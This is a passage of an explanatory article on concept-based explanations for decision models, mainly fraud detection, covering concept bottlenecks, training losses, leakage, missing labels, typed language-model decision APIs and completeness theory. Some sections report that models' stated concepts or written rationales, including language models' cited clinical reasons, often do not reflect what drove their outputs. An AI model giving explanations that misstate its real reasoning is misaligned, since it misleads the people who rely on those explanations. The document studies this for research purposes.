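# Decision models that explain themselves with human-defined concepts, and how concept coverage limits the explanations

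## What it means to explain a decision with concepts

In concept-based explanation, a machine learning model outputs its decision on a case along with the properties of the case that a specialist would name when reasoning about it. A model for card payments might output "fraud" with "suspicious delivery", and a model for skin images might output "melanoma" with "irregular streaks". Specialists list the properties in advance, and the model learns to recognise them from labelled examples. The model cannot report a property that is missing from the list, and it tends to learn a listed property badly if few examples carry its label.

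*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes how a card payment to an online retailer is checked for fraud. The payment first passes through fixed rules, one of which might be triggered by an unusual amount. A model then gives the payment a risk score. The system automatically accepts payments with very low scores and rejects those with very high ones. A payment with a score in between goes to a fraud analyst, who looks at the order, the score and any explanation of the score, and then accepts or rejects the payment.

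### Features and concepts

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain a model's decision. Methods such as LIME and SHAP give each of the model's inputs, or features, a number for how much it pushed the score up or down. For the payment above, the top feature might be "MCC=7801", an example from *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021). MCC stands for merchant category code, which Visa describes as a four-digit code for a retailer's type of business. The Virginia Department of Accounts' *COV MCC Restriction Table* lists code 7801 as a government-licensed online casino in the United States. An analyst who knows this still has to work out why it matters for the payment she is reviewing.

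Belém and colleagues prefer "suspicious payment" to the merchant code as an explanation for readers who know the field but not the model, such as fraud analysts or doctors. The attribution list is more useful to a data scientist who built the features and wants to know which of them drive the score. The concept is also vaguer than the code. Anyone can check a merchant code against the record, but checking "suspicious payment" means making much the same judgement again.

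A concept is a property of a case that people in the field name and use when they reason. The concept taxonomy is the list of concepts that experts draw up for one decision task, often arranged in groups. For example, the taxonomy of Balayan and colleagues puts "malformed addresses" and "malformed name" under the broader "suspicious billing shipping". A training case can have a decision label, which records the outcome (here fraud or legitimate), and concept labels, which record whether the case shows each concept on the list. We can write a case as a triple (*x*, *c*, *y*), where *x* holds the features, *c* is a row of zeros and ones with one entry per concept, and *y* is the decision label.

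Payment fraud systems already store the outcome of each payment, so decision labels are plentiful, but concept labels are scarce. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that having *m* concepts in a task multiplies the cost of annotation by *m*, which they regard as the main barrier to using concept-based models in practice.

Models that learn to output concepts during training need concept labels. The strictest design, the concept bottleneck model, computes its decision from the predicted concepts alone. Skirzyński and colleagues find the same structure in recent systems where a language model answers a fixed set of questions about a case, and a rule then turns the answers into a decision.

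Other methods look for concepts inside a model that was trained without them. One method uses a concept activation vector, which is a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "feathers", and measures how sensitive the output "bird" is to movement in that direction. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) objects that such methods show how much a concept matters for a whole class of cases, which is of little help to an analyst judging a single payment. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also notes that concept explanations made after training are not always faithful to the model.

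### What "explanation quality" can mean

Someone who calls a concept explanation good may mean that it agrees with what an expert sees in the case, that the model's decision depends on the concepts, or that a person decides better with the explanation than without it. Papers often measure one of these and discuss the result as if it showed another.

Agreement with the expert is the easiest to measure. Researchers ask analysts to label some payments, then compare the labels with the model's concept predictions. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. Bento and colleagues make a similar distinction in their system, which gives analysts a "data explanation"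 (the concepts present in this payment) and a "classifier explanation" (how much each concept contributed to the score).

An explanation can agree perfectly with the expert and still have nothing to do with the decision. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give a simple example of a model with a layer of concept scores and one extra, unnamed unit that provides a side path from the input to the decision. If training puts the answer into that unit, the final layer can compute the decision from the unit alone, without using the concepts.

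In the card payment example, the model outputs "fraud" and "suspicious delivery". The analyst looks at the delivery address and agrees that it is suspicious, but when she switches that concept off, the fraud score doesn't change. The explanation is therefore useless as an account of why the model flagged the payment, even though every concept score in the model may be correct.

To detect this, Debot and Marra propose running the model normally, running it again with the side path cut off from the input, and counting how often the two decisions agree. Models they had trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the side path, even on a task where the concepts held all the necessary information, so the constructed case is plausible.

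Even without the side path, concept scores can rest on the wrong evidence. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined models that recognise bird species through concepts such as "curved beak". Some of their models scored concepts about the body, wings and tail using the bird's head. The species is often recognisable from the head, and the training labels gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so these scores still matched the labels. A person who inspects the wing and corrects the wing concept is then changing a number that the model has learned to use as a sign of the species.

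Language models that write out their reasons show a related gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts that models cited had driven their answers. This was true for 19.2% of 156 cited symptoms and 31.8% of 170 cited anatomical terms, the most faithful of the reported categories. A free-text rationale is less constrained than a trained concept output, so these percentages should not be applied to fraud models, but they make it hard to assume faithfulness by default.

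Finding out whether concepts help people decide takes an experiment with people. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reported one for feature attribution, which measured the speed and accuracy of three professional fraud analysts. For concepts, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in all. In one, people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. They got 76% right unaided, 81% when they saw the model's verdict, and 83% when they saw both the verdict and the detected concepts. The increase from 81% to 83% was not statistically significant. On the emails that the model had misjudged, though, people who saw the concepts as well as the verdict got 68% right, against 55% for those who saw the verdict alone, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Concepts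 may therefore do more to help people resist a wrong verdict than to raise their overall accuracy, at least on this task.

### Taxonomy coverage, label coverage and case coverage

The word "coverage" also has several uses in this field, and the failures behind them call for different repairs.

Taxonomy coverage is how fully the listed concepts capture what determines the decision. Full coverage is called completeness. The model of Balayan and colleagues has twelve concepts. Nine indicate a problem with the items, the IP address, the billing and shipping details, the delivery, the email, the payment, the device, the customer or the speed of ordering, and three describe payments that look legitimate. Suppose a fraudster talks a genuine customer into placing an order with her own card and device. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) sorts frauds that target people into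 21 families by the kind of trust the attacker exploits, but none of the twelve concepts describes deceiving the buyer. The model might still give the payment a high risk score, but its explanation would have to come from the list and could quite possibly be "all details match".

A list of concepts that was adequate when experts wrote it can also go out of date. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023) describes how fraudsters switched to many small transactions, known as smurfing, after detection models had learned to catch one pattern. Some researchers therefore search for types of fraud that have no name yet. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025), for example, searches financial data for small clusters of activity that move in lockstep.

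Label coverage is how many training cases are labeled for each concept, and how many of those labels mark the concept as present. Balayan and colleagues had "suspicious delivery" on their concept list, but their model separated payments with that concept from payments without it only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.6467, on a scale explained below), against 0.9156 for "suspicious payment". They had produced their training labels automatically from the rules each payment triggered, and only five rules, all rarely triggered, pointed to "suspicious delivery". They suggest that the shortage of labels caused the poor result, which is plausible, but they did not test this by adding labels. More labels might fix this kind of failure, but they would not help with the deceived customer, whose concept is not on the list.

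Case coverage is the share of cases for which a model gives an explanation or decision instead of abstaining. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) let a model abstain whenever its probability lies between a threshold τ and 1 − τ. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that nine in ten of the payments scored at 0.9 really are fraud, the model's decisions are right at least 1 − τ of the time, which is 90% when τ is 0.1. But abstaining lowers case coverage. If a gang learns to imitate ordinary holiday shopping and its payments all score near 0.5, the model abstains on nearly all of them and leaves them for analysts to decide.

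Joren and colleagues recover some of these cases by asking a person to confirm only the uncertain concepts that would most affect the decision. In the payment example, an analyst might answer one question about the delivery address instead of reviewing the entire order.

A model that never abstains covers every case, even when its list lacks the concepts needed to explain some of them. High case coverage is therefore not evidence of good taxonomy coverage.

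### Recall at a fixed false positive rate, AUC and average precision

A model gives each payment a score, and the system flags payments that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Payment firms fix the false positive rate at a level their honest customers will tolerate and measure recall at that rate.

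Balayan and colleagues' best model caught 22.81% of fraud at a false positive rate of 3%, on test data in which 1.5% of payments were fraudulent. Out of 100,000 payments, 1,500 would be fraudulent and the model would catch about 342. It would also flag 2,955 legitimate payments, so roughly one flag in ten would be correct. The false positive rate is a share of legitimate payments, which far outnumber fraudulent ones, so it does not directly measure how often a flag is correct. Belém and colleagues allow a false positive rate of 5%, so their recall figures cannot be compared directly with those at 3%.

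AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a random case with the property scores higher than a random case without it, so it doesn't require choosing a cutoff score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that cases with the property tend to score lower than cases without it. Bento and colleagues use AUC for concepts because they aren't targeting a particular false positive rate for them.

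Average precision also measures the quality of the ranking, but it gives more weight to the top. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property. For each case that has the property, precision is calculated as if that case and all those ranked above it were flagged. Average precision is the mean of these values.

An example shows how the measures differ. Ten payments are ranked by their score for "suspicious delivery", and the concept is actually present in those ranked 1, 3 and 6.

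- Average precision is the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, about 0.72.
- There are 21 ways to pair a payment that has the concept with one that lacks it, and the one that has it ranks higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is about 0.81.
- If the firm tolerates one wrong flag among the seven payments without the concept, the line falls below rank 3 and recall is two thirds.

If the concept becomes rarer, with ten payments replacing each one that lacked it, AUC stays at 0.81 and recall at the same false positive rate stays at two thirds, but average precision drops to about 0.42. A random ranking would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of cases that have the concept, so 0.3 may be respectable for a rare concept and poor for a common one. Belém and colleagues report mean average precision, the mean of several such values, partly because it does not require a set number of concepts per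 explanation.

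## How one model is trained to predict concepts and a decision

A neural network can output the decision "fraud" and the concept "suspicious delivery" in several ways. It can treat the pair as a single answer, predict the two side by side, or predict the concept first and compute the decision from it. Developers can train all of these designs on the same data, which contains features, concept labels and a decision label for each case. The designs differ in whether the decision depends on the concept, which determines whether an analyst who corrects the concept also changes the decision.

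### One label for each pair of decision and explanation

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed the simplest design in *TED: Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions*. Each training case comes with a decision and an explanation, which the developer combines into one label. Any classifier that can choose between several classes can be trained to predict this label, and a lookup table then splits each prediction back into a decision and an explanation.

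In one experiment, a classifier chose tic-tac-toe moves. For each position, it had to pick one of nine squares and one of four reasons, such as completing a row or blocking the opponent, which makes 36 combined labels. The other experiment used loan applications. Learning the explanations reduced the classifiers' accuracy on the decisions only slightly or not at all. But simple rules had generated the explanations in both experiments. A classifier can learn a simple rule more easily than an expert's judgement, so the results are weak evidence about explanations written by people.

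The method suits tasks where each decision has one reason from a short list. A payment can show any subset of twelve fraud concepts, which gives 4,096 possible explanations and, with two decisions, 8,192 combined labels. Fraud analysts working with Balayan and colleagues labelled 1,561 payments, so most of these combinations would have no example. The classifier would also treat "suspicious delivery" alone and "suspicious delivery" with "suspicious email" as separate classes and have to learn each from its own examples.

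### Two outputs side by side

Giving each concept its own output avoids this explosion. The first layers of the network turn the features into intermediate values. Two separate output layers then use those values, one to compute a probability for each concept and the other to compute the probability of fraud. Twelve concepts need twelve outputs, and every payment with a suspicious delivery helps the network learn that concept, whatever else is wrong with the payment.

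Because the two tasks share the first layers, learning one can help with the other. For example, a network that has learned to detect mismatched addresses to predict a concept can use the same intermediate value to detect fraud. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared several designs on identifying birds, and a model with parallel outputs, which shares layers in this way, made the fewest errors.

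However, the two outputs can disagree about the same payment. Suppose one of the shared values rises when the addresses don't match and another rises when the customer has tried many cards. The output for "suspicious delivery" might use only the first value, and the output for fraud only the second. Both outputs could be accurate on average, but training doesn't penalise them for disagreeing on a particular payment, so the model might give a payment a fraud probability of 0.95 and explain it with "all details match".

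Koh and colleagues point out that the decision in a parallel model does not depend on the predicted concepts, so correcting a concept leaves the decision unchanged. The concepts may still describe the payment correctly and direct the analyst to the right part of the order. But although the same network predicts both the concepts and the fraud score, the concepts need not be the reason for the score.

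### Concepts first, then the decision

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, *g*, predicts the concepts from the features *x*, ĉ = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, computes the decision from those predictions alone, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). A developer can turn an existing network into such a model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then adding a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label.

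Koh and colleagues built one model that graded arthritis from knee X-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identified birds through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. In the bird model, *f* was a logistic regression, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights show how much each attribute counts towards each species. In the knee model, *f* was a three-layer neural network, which is harder to interpret even though its inputs are named concepts.

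The fraud model of Balayan and colleagues, JOEL ("Jointly learned cOncept-based ExpLanations"), has the same arrangement. It passes each payment through ordinary hidden layers, then a layer of concepts, then a decision layer. The closely related model of Belém and colleagues gives each concept its own probability between 0 and 1, so several concepts can be present at once, while the probabilities of the possible decisions add up to 1.

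Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training *f* and *g*.

In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concept labels from the features, and *f* learns to predict the decision from the true concept labels. Over the training cases, *g* minimises the sum of *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*) and *f* minimises the sum of *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*c*), *y*), where each *L* is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The predictions of *g*, including its mistakes, reach *f* only when the model is in use.

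Sequential training starts with the same *g*, but trains *f* on the predictions of *g* instead of the true concept labels, so *f* minimises the sum of *L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*). This lets *f* adapt to the mistakes of *g*. If *g* recognises suspicious deliveries barely better than chance, *f* will learn to give that score little weight. With independent training, *f* would weight the score as if it were the true concept label, so the errors of *g* would harm its decisions more.

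When an analyst corrects the delivery concept, though, the independently trained *f* has an advantage, because it gives full weight to the corrected value. The sequentially trained *f* has learned to discount that concept, so its output may hardly change. A developer choosing between the two therefore has to consider whether people will correct concepts.

Joint training adjusts *f* and *g* at the same time to minimise a weighted sum:

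*L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *L*<sub>C,j</sub>(*g*(*x*), *c*)

The sum runs over the concepts, and λ sets how much weight they get. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows large, the result approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the network's concept predictions can depart from the labels if that improves the decision.

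For yes-or-no concepts, the independently trained *f* learns from zeros and ones. In sequential and joint training, Koh and colleagues instead gave *f* the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. A logit can be any number, so it can carry more information than a zero or a one.

### The joint loss, worked through

Belém and colleagues write the joint loss with a single weight α between 0 and 1:

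*L* = α *L*<sub>decision</sub> + (1 − α) *L*<sub>concepts</sub>

If *L*<sub>concepts</sub> is the mean loss over *m* concepts, this is equivalent to the formula of Koh and colleagues with λ = (1 − α)/(α*m*). A small λ can still give the concepts substantial weight, because their formula adds up the concept losses instead of averaging them. For birds, they used λ = 0.01 with 112 attributes, which corresponds to an α of about 0.47, so the species loss and the mean attribute loss had nearly equal weight.

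The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is binary cross-entropy. For a predicted probability ĉ<sub>j</sub> and a label *c*<sub>j</sub> of 0 or 1, it is

*L*<sub>j</sub> = −[*c*<sub>j</sub> ln ĉ<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *c*<sub>j</sub>) ln(1 − ĉ<sub>j</sub>)]

Only one of the two terms counts in any given case. If the concept is present, the loss is −ln ĉ<sub>j</sub>, which penalises a low prediction. If it is absent, the loss is −ln(1 − ĉ<sub>j</sub>), which penalises a high one. Here is a fraudulent payment with three concepts:

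| Output | Label | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious payment | 1 | 0.9 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| Suspicious email | 0 | 0.2 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |
| Suspicious delivery | 1 | 0.6 | −ln 0.6 = 0.511 |
| Fraud (the decision) | 1 | 0.7 | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 |

The mean concept loss is 0.280 and the decision loss is 0.357. With α = 0.5, the total is 0.318.

The formula that Balayan and colleagues print for JOEL's concept loss includes only the term for concepts that are present. In this example, "suspicious email" would therefore add nothing to the loss, even if the model predicted it with near certainty. A network could bring the concept loss close to zero by predicting every concept for every payment. The omission is probably a slip in the printed formula, since JOEL separated payments with "suspicious payment" from the rest quite well, which would be surprising if its concept loss never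 penalised false alarms. A reimplementation should also include the term for absent concepts.

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the network's weights. It uses the gradient to set the direction of each change. If the gradient for a score is negative, raising the score would lower the loss. In a jointly trained bottleneck, each concept score affects the loss directly through the concept loss and indirectly through the decision. Balayan and colleagues show that the gradient at the concept layer is the sum of these two effects.

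To see what this can do, suppose the decision layer is a logistic regression with a weight *w*<sub>j</sub> of 2 on each concept probability. For the logit behind concept *j*, the two parts of the gradient are:

- from the concept loss, (1 − α)(ĉ<sub>j</sub> − *c*<sub>j</sub>)/*m*
- from the decision loss, α(ŷ − *y*) *w*<sub>j</sub> ĉ<sub>j</sub>(1 − ĉ<sub>j</sub>)

For "suspicious delivery", these are −0.067 and −0.072. Both are negative, so both push the score up, which is right because the concept is present. For "suspicious email", they are +0.033 and −0.048. The concept label pushes the score down, but the decision label pushes it up, since a higher email score would bring the fraud prediction closer to 1. The upward push is stronger and the sum is −0.015, so this training step raises the "suspicious email" score for a payment whose email is fine.

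A single step like this does little harm, and on other payments the email label may outweigh the decision label. But if the decision label keeps outweighing it, the email score becomes partly a fraud score. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information about the decision that isn't part of what the concepts mean. In independent and sequential training, the decision loss doesn't update *g*, so it can't push the email score in this way. However, a sequentially trained *f* can still use any other information that the scores contain.

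### Missing labels and absent concepts

If nobody recorded whether the delivery in the example was suspicious, the developer can leave that concept out of the loss for this payment or enter a 0, as if an analyst had looked and found nothing suspicious. Leaving it out gives a mean concept loss of (0.105 + 0.223)/2 = 0.164. Entering a 0 changes the third loss to −ln 0.4 = 0.916 and the mean to 0.415.

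The loss is lower only because the model has been checked on less, not because it has improved. The direction of training matters more. With the correct label, the concept part of the gradient for "suspicious delivery" is −0.067, which raises the score. With the label left out, it is zero. With a false 0, it is +0.1, which lowers the score more strongly than the correct label would have raised it.

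When labels are scarce, false zeros can far outnumber the real labels. For example, analysts might label 1,000 payments out of a million and find a suspicious delivery in 300 of them. If the developer skips the unlabelled payments, 30% of the concept's training examples are positive. If the developer enters zeros for them, the share drops to 0.03%, and the model can achieve a very low loss by predicting "absent" for every payment.

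False zeros can cause errors even when they are less extreme. Suppose the training data record a random fifth of the suspicious deliveries and mark the rest as absent. With enough data, a model will learn to output about a fifth of the true probability. It may still rank payments correctly, so its AUC could still be high, but a delivery that is almost certainly suspicious would score near 0.2 and be left out of an explanation that lists concepts above 0.5. If the recorded fifth is not random, for instance because it includes only deliveries to hotels, the ranking gets worse too.

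Labels that come from rules are especially prone to this problem. Like Balayan and colleagues, Belém and colleagues took their concept labels from triggered rules, a method called distant supervision. Each label is either zero or one, with no value for "unknown", so a suspicious delivery that no rule catches gets the same labels as a delivery with nothing wrong.

The problem is also common in research data. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed the ten datasets that researchers use most for concept bottleneck models and found that five had unrecorded concept values. In bird photographs, for example, an attribute may be "not visible", and in chest X-rays a finding may be "not mentioned". A radiologist may not have mentioned a finding because it was absent or because the X-ray was taken to check for something else.

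In their benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues skip missing labels by default. They also let researchers remove labels unevenly, so that a label is three times as likely to be missing when the concept is present as when it is absent. Skipping does not fully solve the problem in that case, because a model trained on the remaining labels will underestimate how common the concept is. For example, if a concept is present in half of the cases, and 60% of the "present" labels but only 20% of the "absent" ones are missing, only a third of the remaining labels are "present".

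Scarce concept labels cause a further problem in joint training. A payment without concept labels usually still has a decision label, so it contributes to the decision loss. In the example with a million payments, 999,000 would affect the concept layer only through the fraud label. Training on these payments could change what the twelve concept scores represent, and only the 1,000 payments with concept labels would counteract that. Leaving the missing labels out of the loss doesn't remove this problem, but developers can counter it by giving the payments with concept labels more weight or by training the concepts separately.

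### Designs that carry more than the named concepts

A strict bottleneck can lose accuracy when the concept list omits something important, so developers have designed models that keep the named concepts but let additional information reach the decision.

The most direct way to let the decision use information outside the concepts is to add a side path, which gives the decision layer unnamed values computed from the features along with the concept scores. A model with a side path might give a high fraud score to a deceived customer even though her type of fraud is missing from the concept list, because the unnamed values reflect that she has never bought gift cards before. The explanation would not mention that reason.

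A side path also makes concept correction less reliable. Koh and colleagues note that correcting one concept in such a model does not isolate its effect, because the side path still carries information from the input. For example, an analyst might call the customer and then mark the delivery as fine, which would lower the concept score to zero. But the unnamed values may still reflect the unusual address, and the fraud score would then stay high.

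A concept embedding model, or CEM, stores the additional information in the concepts by representing each one as a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. For each case, it computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. With twelve concepts and vectors of sixteen numbers, the decision layer receives 192 numbers instead of twelve. The vector for "suspicious delivery" can hold details about the address or anything else that helps the decision. When a person corrects the concept to "present", the model uses the "present" vector it computed from that case's input, so the details remain.

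A probabilistic concept bottleneck model, or ProbCBM, represents each concept as a Gaussian distribution over such vectors. A wide distribution means that the model's prediction is uncertain, perhaps because a branch hides the bird's wing. Correction works differently than in CEM. As Skirzyński and colleagues describe it, the model replaces the vector it computed from the image with a fixed one that it has learned for "present" or "absent". This makes the correction cleaner but loses any useful details in the original vector.

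An energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) assigns an energy to each combination of an input, a set of concept values and a decision. The energy is low when the three fit together well, and the model searches for the concepts and decision with the lowest energy. It detects the concepts from an encoding of the image and, until someone corrects a concept, predicts the decision from the same encoding. Like CEM and ProbCBM, it can therefore base a decision on information that the listed concepts do not express.

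With any of these designs, a concept missing from the list can still influence the decision. But the explanation includes only the listed concepts, which may account for less of the model's decisions as it makes better use of the additional information. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the experts' list is complete.

### Language models that answer fixed questions

The designs described so far need concept labels for training. In 2026, several companies released products that use a general language model to recognize concepts instead. Skirzyński and colleagues call them typed decision models. The developer writes questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the language model returns a probability for each answer, and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into an action. The questions replace the concepts, and the rule replaces *f*.

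TypeSafe AI released one of these models, Jev, in early access in September 2026. In a customer support example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. Jev answers every question separately from the same data, so an error in one answer doesn't spread to the next. However, several answers can be wrong for the same reason, such as a misleading phrase in the message.

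OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which it made generally available in October 2026. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), a developer can send up to 400 questions in one request, and each question has one of three forms. A predicate gives the probability that something is true, for example that a product in a photograph has visible damage. A choice gives one of several options, such as return, exchange or repair. A score places the case on a scale.

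The score is an average of the levels on the scale, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives damage levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 2.2. The score doesn't show how the probabilities are spread, so a model that splits them between "no damage" and "destroyed" can return the same score as one that gives moderate damage a high probability.

The developer's rule can also send uncertain cases to a person. In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer writes that a shop has charged her twice, and the model assigns her message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95. The program forwards the message automatically if the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to an employee. Raising the threshold lowers case coverage, as it does for a fraud model that abstains.

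OpenAI also recommends adding an option such as "other" for cases that fit none of the listed answers. Without it, these cases would have to go under an answer that doesn't fit. If many messages end up under "other", the taxonomy probably lacks a category, but someone has to read the messages to find out which one.

Typed decision models most closely resemble independently trained bottlenecks, because the rule did not affect how the language model learned to answer. If the rule uses only yes-or-no answers, little information can leak through small differences in the scores. The developer doesn't need thousands of concept labels for training but does need some to check the answers, since a language model may apply the term "suspicious delivery" differently from the company's analysts. The questions also have to be narrower than the decision, because if the only question is "Should we block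 this payment?", the system gives a typed answer without an explanation.

### Whether the design makes the explanation faithful

Belém and colleagues feed the concepts into the decision because they want faithful explanations. They argue that a model with parallel outputs may learn decisions that are "decoupled from the explanations". In a strict bottleneck, by contrast, two payments with identical concept scores must receive the same decision.

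Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who asks whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a narrow joint space. She can find out by changing the model's score for that concept. This test shows how the model makes its prediction, not what causes the disease. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing it, so changing the swelling score could alter the prediction even if treating the swelling would not alter the arthritis.

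But the guarantee covers the concept scores, not what the concepts mean. Balayan and colleagues concede that JOEL's use of concepts in explanations does not necessarily mean that the network "leverages their meaning" when it makes a decision. They still expect the concepts and the decision to be closely related, because the fraud taxonomy describes patterns of fraud. That is reasonable to expect of the labels, but the network could still use the scores in a way that doesn't reflect what the concepts mean.

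In the simplest failure, the decision layer gives a concept a weight of zero, but the model can still display that concept beside a rejected payment. Readers could not detect this from a list of detected concepts unless it also showed how much each one contributed to the decision.

Small differences between concept scores can cause a less visible failure. Suppose a model gives payments with suspicious deliveries a score of 0.90 for that concept, but 0.95 if the retailer is also in a high-fraud type of business. Both scores agree with the label, and the concept loss differs by only about 0.05. But if the decision layer gives the concept a weight of 100, that difference can raise the predicted probability of fraud from 0.08 to 0.92. The analyst sees "suspicious delivery" for both payments, but the model rejects only one of them, because of the retailer's type of business.

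Measuring how well the model predicts concepts would not reveal this, since both scores count as correct. Koh and colleagues recommend taking that measurement before relying on concept corrections, because correcting a score that does not match its concept is unlikely to help. They add that a model can do well on it by using spurious correlations if the test data contain the same ones as the training data.

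In a more direct test, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each concept score to the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.90 and 0.95 both became 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model says are present, so decisions based only on those answers should lose little accuracy. When software had chosen or labelled the concepts, most of their models lost accuracy, by about as much as when the researchers entered the true concept values. Those models had been relying on information in the scores beyond the concepts. With concepts that matched the labelling rule, or that annotators could plausibly have listed, entering the true values helped every architecture more than rounding did. How far a model relies on its concepts' meaning therefore depends on the concepts and their labels as well as on the architecture.

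## What theory says about missing concepts and scarce labels

If a taxonomy lacks a concept that matters, a concept bottleneck model will either make more mistakes or make correct decisions for reasons that its explanations leave out. The outcome depends largely on whether the decision layer receives yes-or-no values or graded scores. When labels are scarce, nobody can tell with much confidence whether the model has learned a concept.

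### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure taxonomy coverage by asking how accurate a predictor can be if it sees only the concept scores. They split a trained network into a first part, which computes internal values from the input, and a second part *h*, which computes the decision from those values. A small extra network *g* then tries to reconstruct the internal values from the concept scores *v*(*x*), and *h* makes a decision from the reconstruction. The completeness score is

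η = (*A*<sub>concepts</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>) / (*A*<sub>model</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>concepts</sub> is the best accuracy that any *g* can achieve, sup<sub>g</sub> P[*y* = argmax<sub>y′</sub> *h*<sub>y′</sub>(*g*(*v*(*x*)))]. *A*<sub>model</sub> is the accuracy of the original network and *A*<sub>random</sub> is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts predict no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they predict as accurately as the original network. Yeh and colleagues note that the score also works for a dataset without a model. A developer can therefore test an expert taxonomy by training a classifier on the true concept labels and measuring how well it predicts the outcome.

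Completeness doesn't always rise steadily as concepts are added to the list. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts still has to guess the outcome, so a list missing one concept has a completeness of 0. A fraud rule could have the same form. If payments are suspicious when either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both, neither concept is useful without the other.

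### Why the decision cannot exceed the concepts

A strict bottleneck must give two payments with the same concept values the same output, even if only one is fraudulent. If those values are correct, a larger decision layer or more training data will not help it separate them.

Mutual information expresses this limit in bits. One bit is the amount of information that settles a fair yes-or-no question. The uncertainty about the outcome is its entropy *H*(*y*), and the mutual information *I*(*c*; *y*) is the amount by which knowing the concepts reduces it. For any decision ŷ = *f*(*c*),

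*I*(ŷ; *y*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *y*)

The prediction ŷ is computed from the concept values, so it adds no information to them and may lose some of the detail they contain. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

### An example with three concepts

Suppose a payment is fraudulent when at least two of three concepts are present: suspicious email, suspicious delivery and suspicious device. Each is present in half of all payments, independently of the others. Real fraud concepts are much rarer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

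With all three concepts, the decision is always right. With only email and delivery, the two concepts agree in half of the payments and settle the outcome. In the other half, the outcome depends on the device, so the model is right only half the time. Its accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. With email alone, accuracy is also 75%, because a payment that has the email concept is fraudulent unless both of the others are absent, which has a probability of ¼.

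The amount of information differs, however. With two concepts, no uncertainty remains for half of the payments and one bit remains for the other half, so the concepts provide 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. With one concept, −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits remain for every payment, so the concept provides 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

| Concepts known | Best accuracy | Completeness | AUC | Information |
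|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Accuracy figures don't show one practical difference between the models. A model with two concepts classifies half of the payments with certainty and could pass the rest to an analyst, whereas a model with one concept has the same 75% confidence on every payment, so there are no obvious cases to pass on.

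A developer who added the concepts one at a time and checked the accuracy after each would also conclude that the second was worthless, because completeness rises from 0 to 0.5 with the first, stays at 0.5 with the second and reaches 1 with the third. ConceptSHAP, a method from Yeh and colleagues, avoids this by averaging each concept's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, it gives each concept a third of the credit.

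For a single yes-or-no concept, nobody needs to train *g* at all. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives the best accuracy directly as

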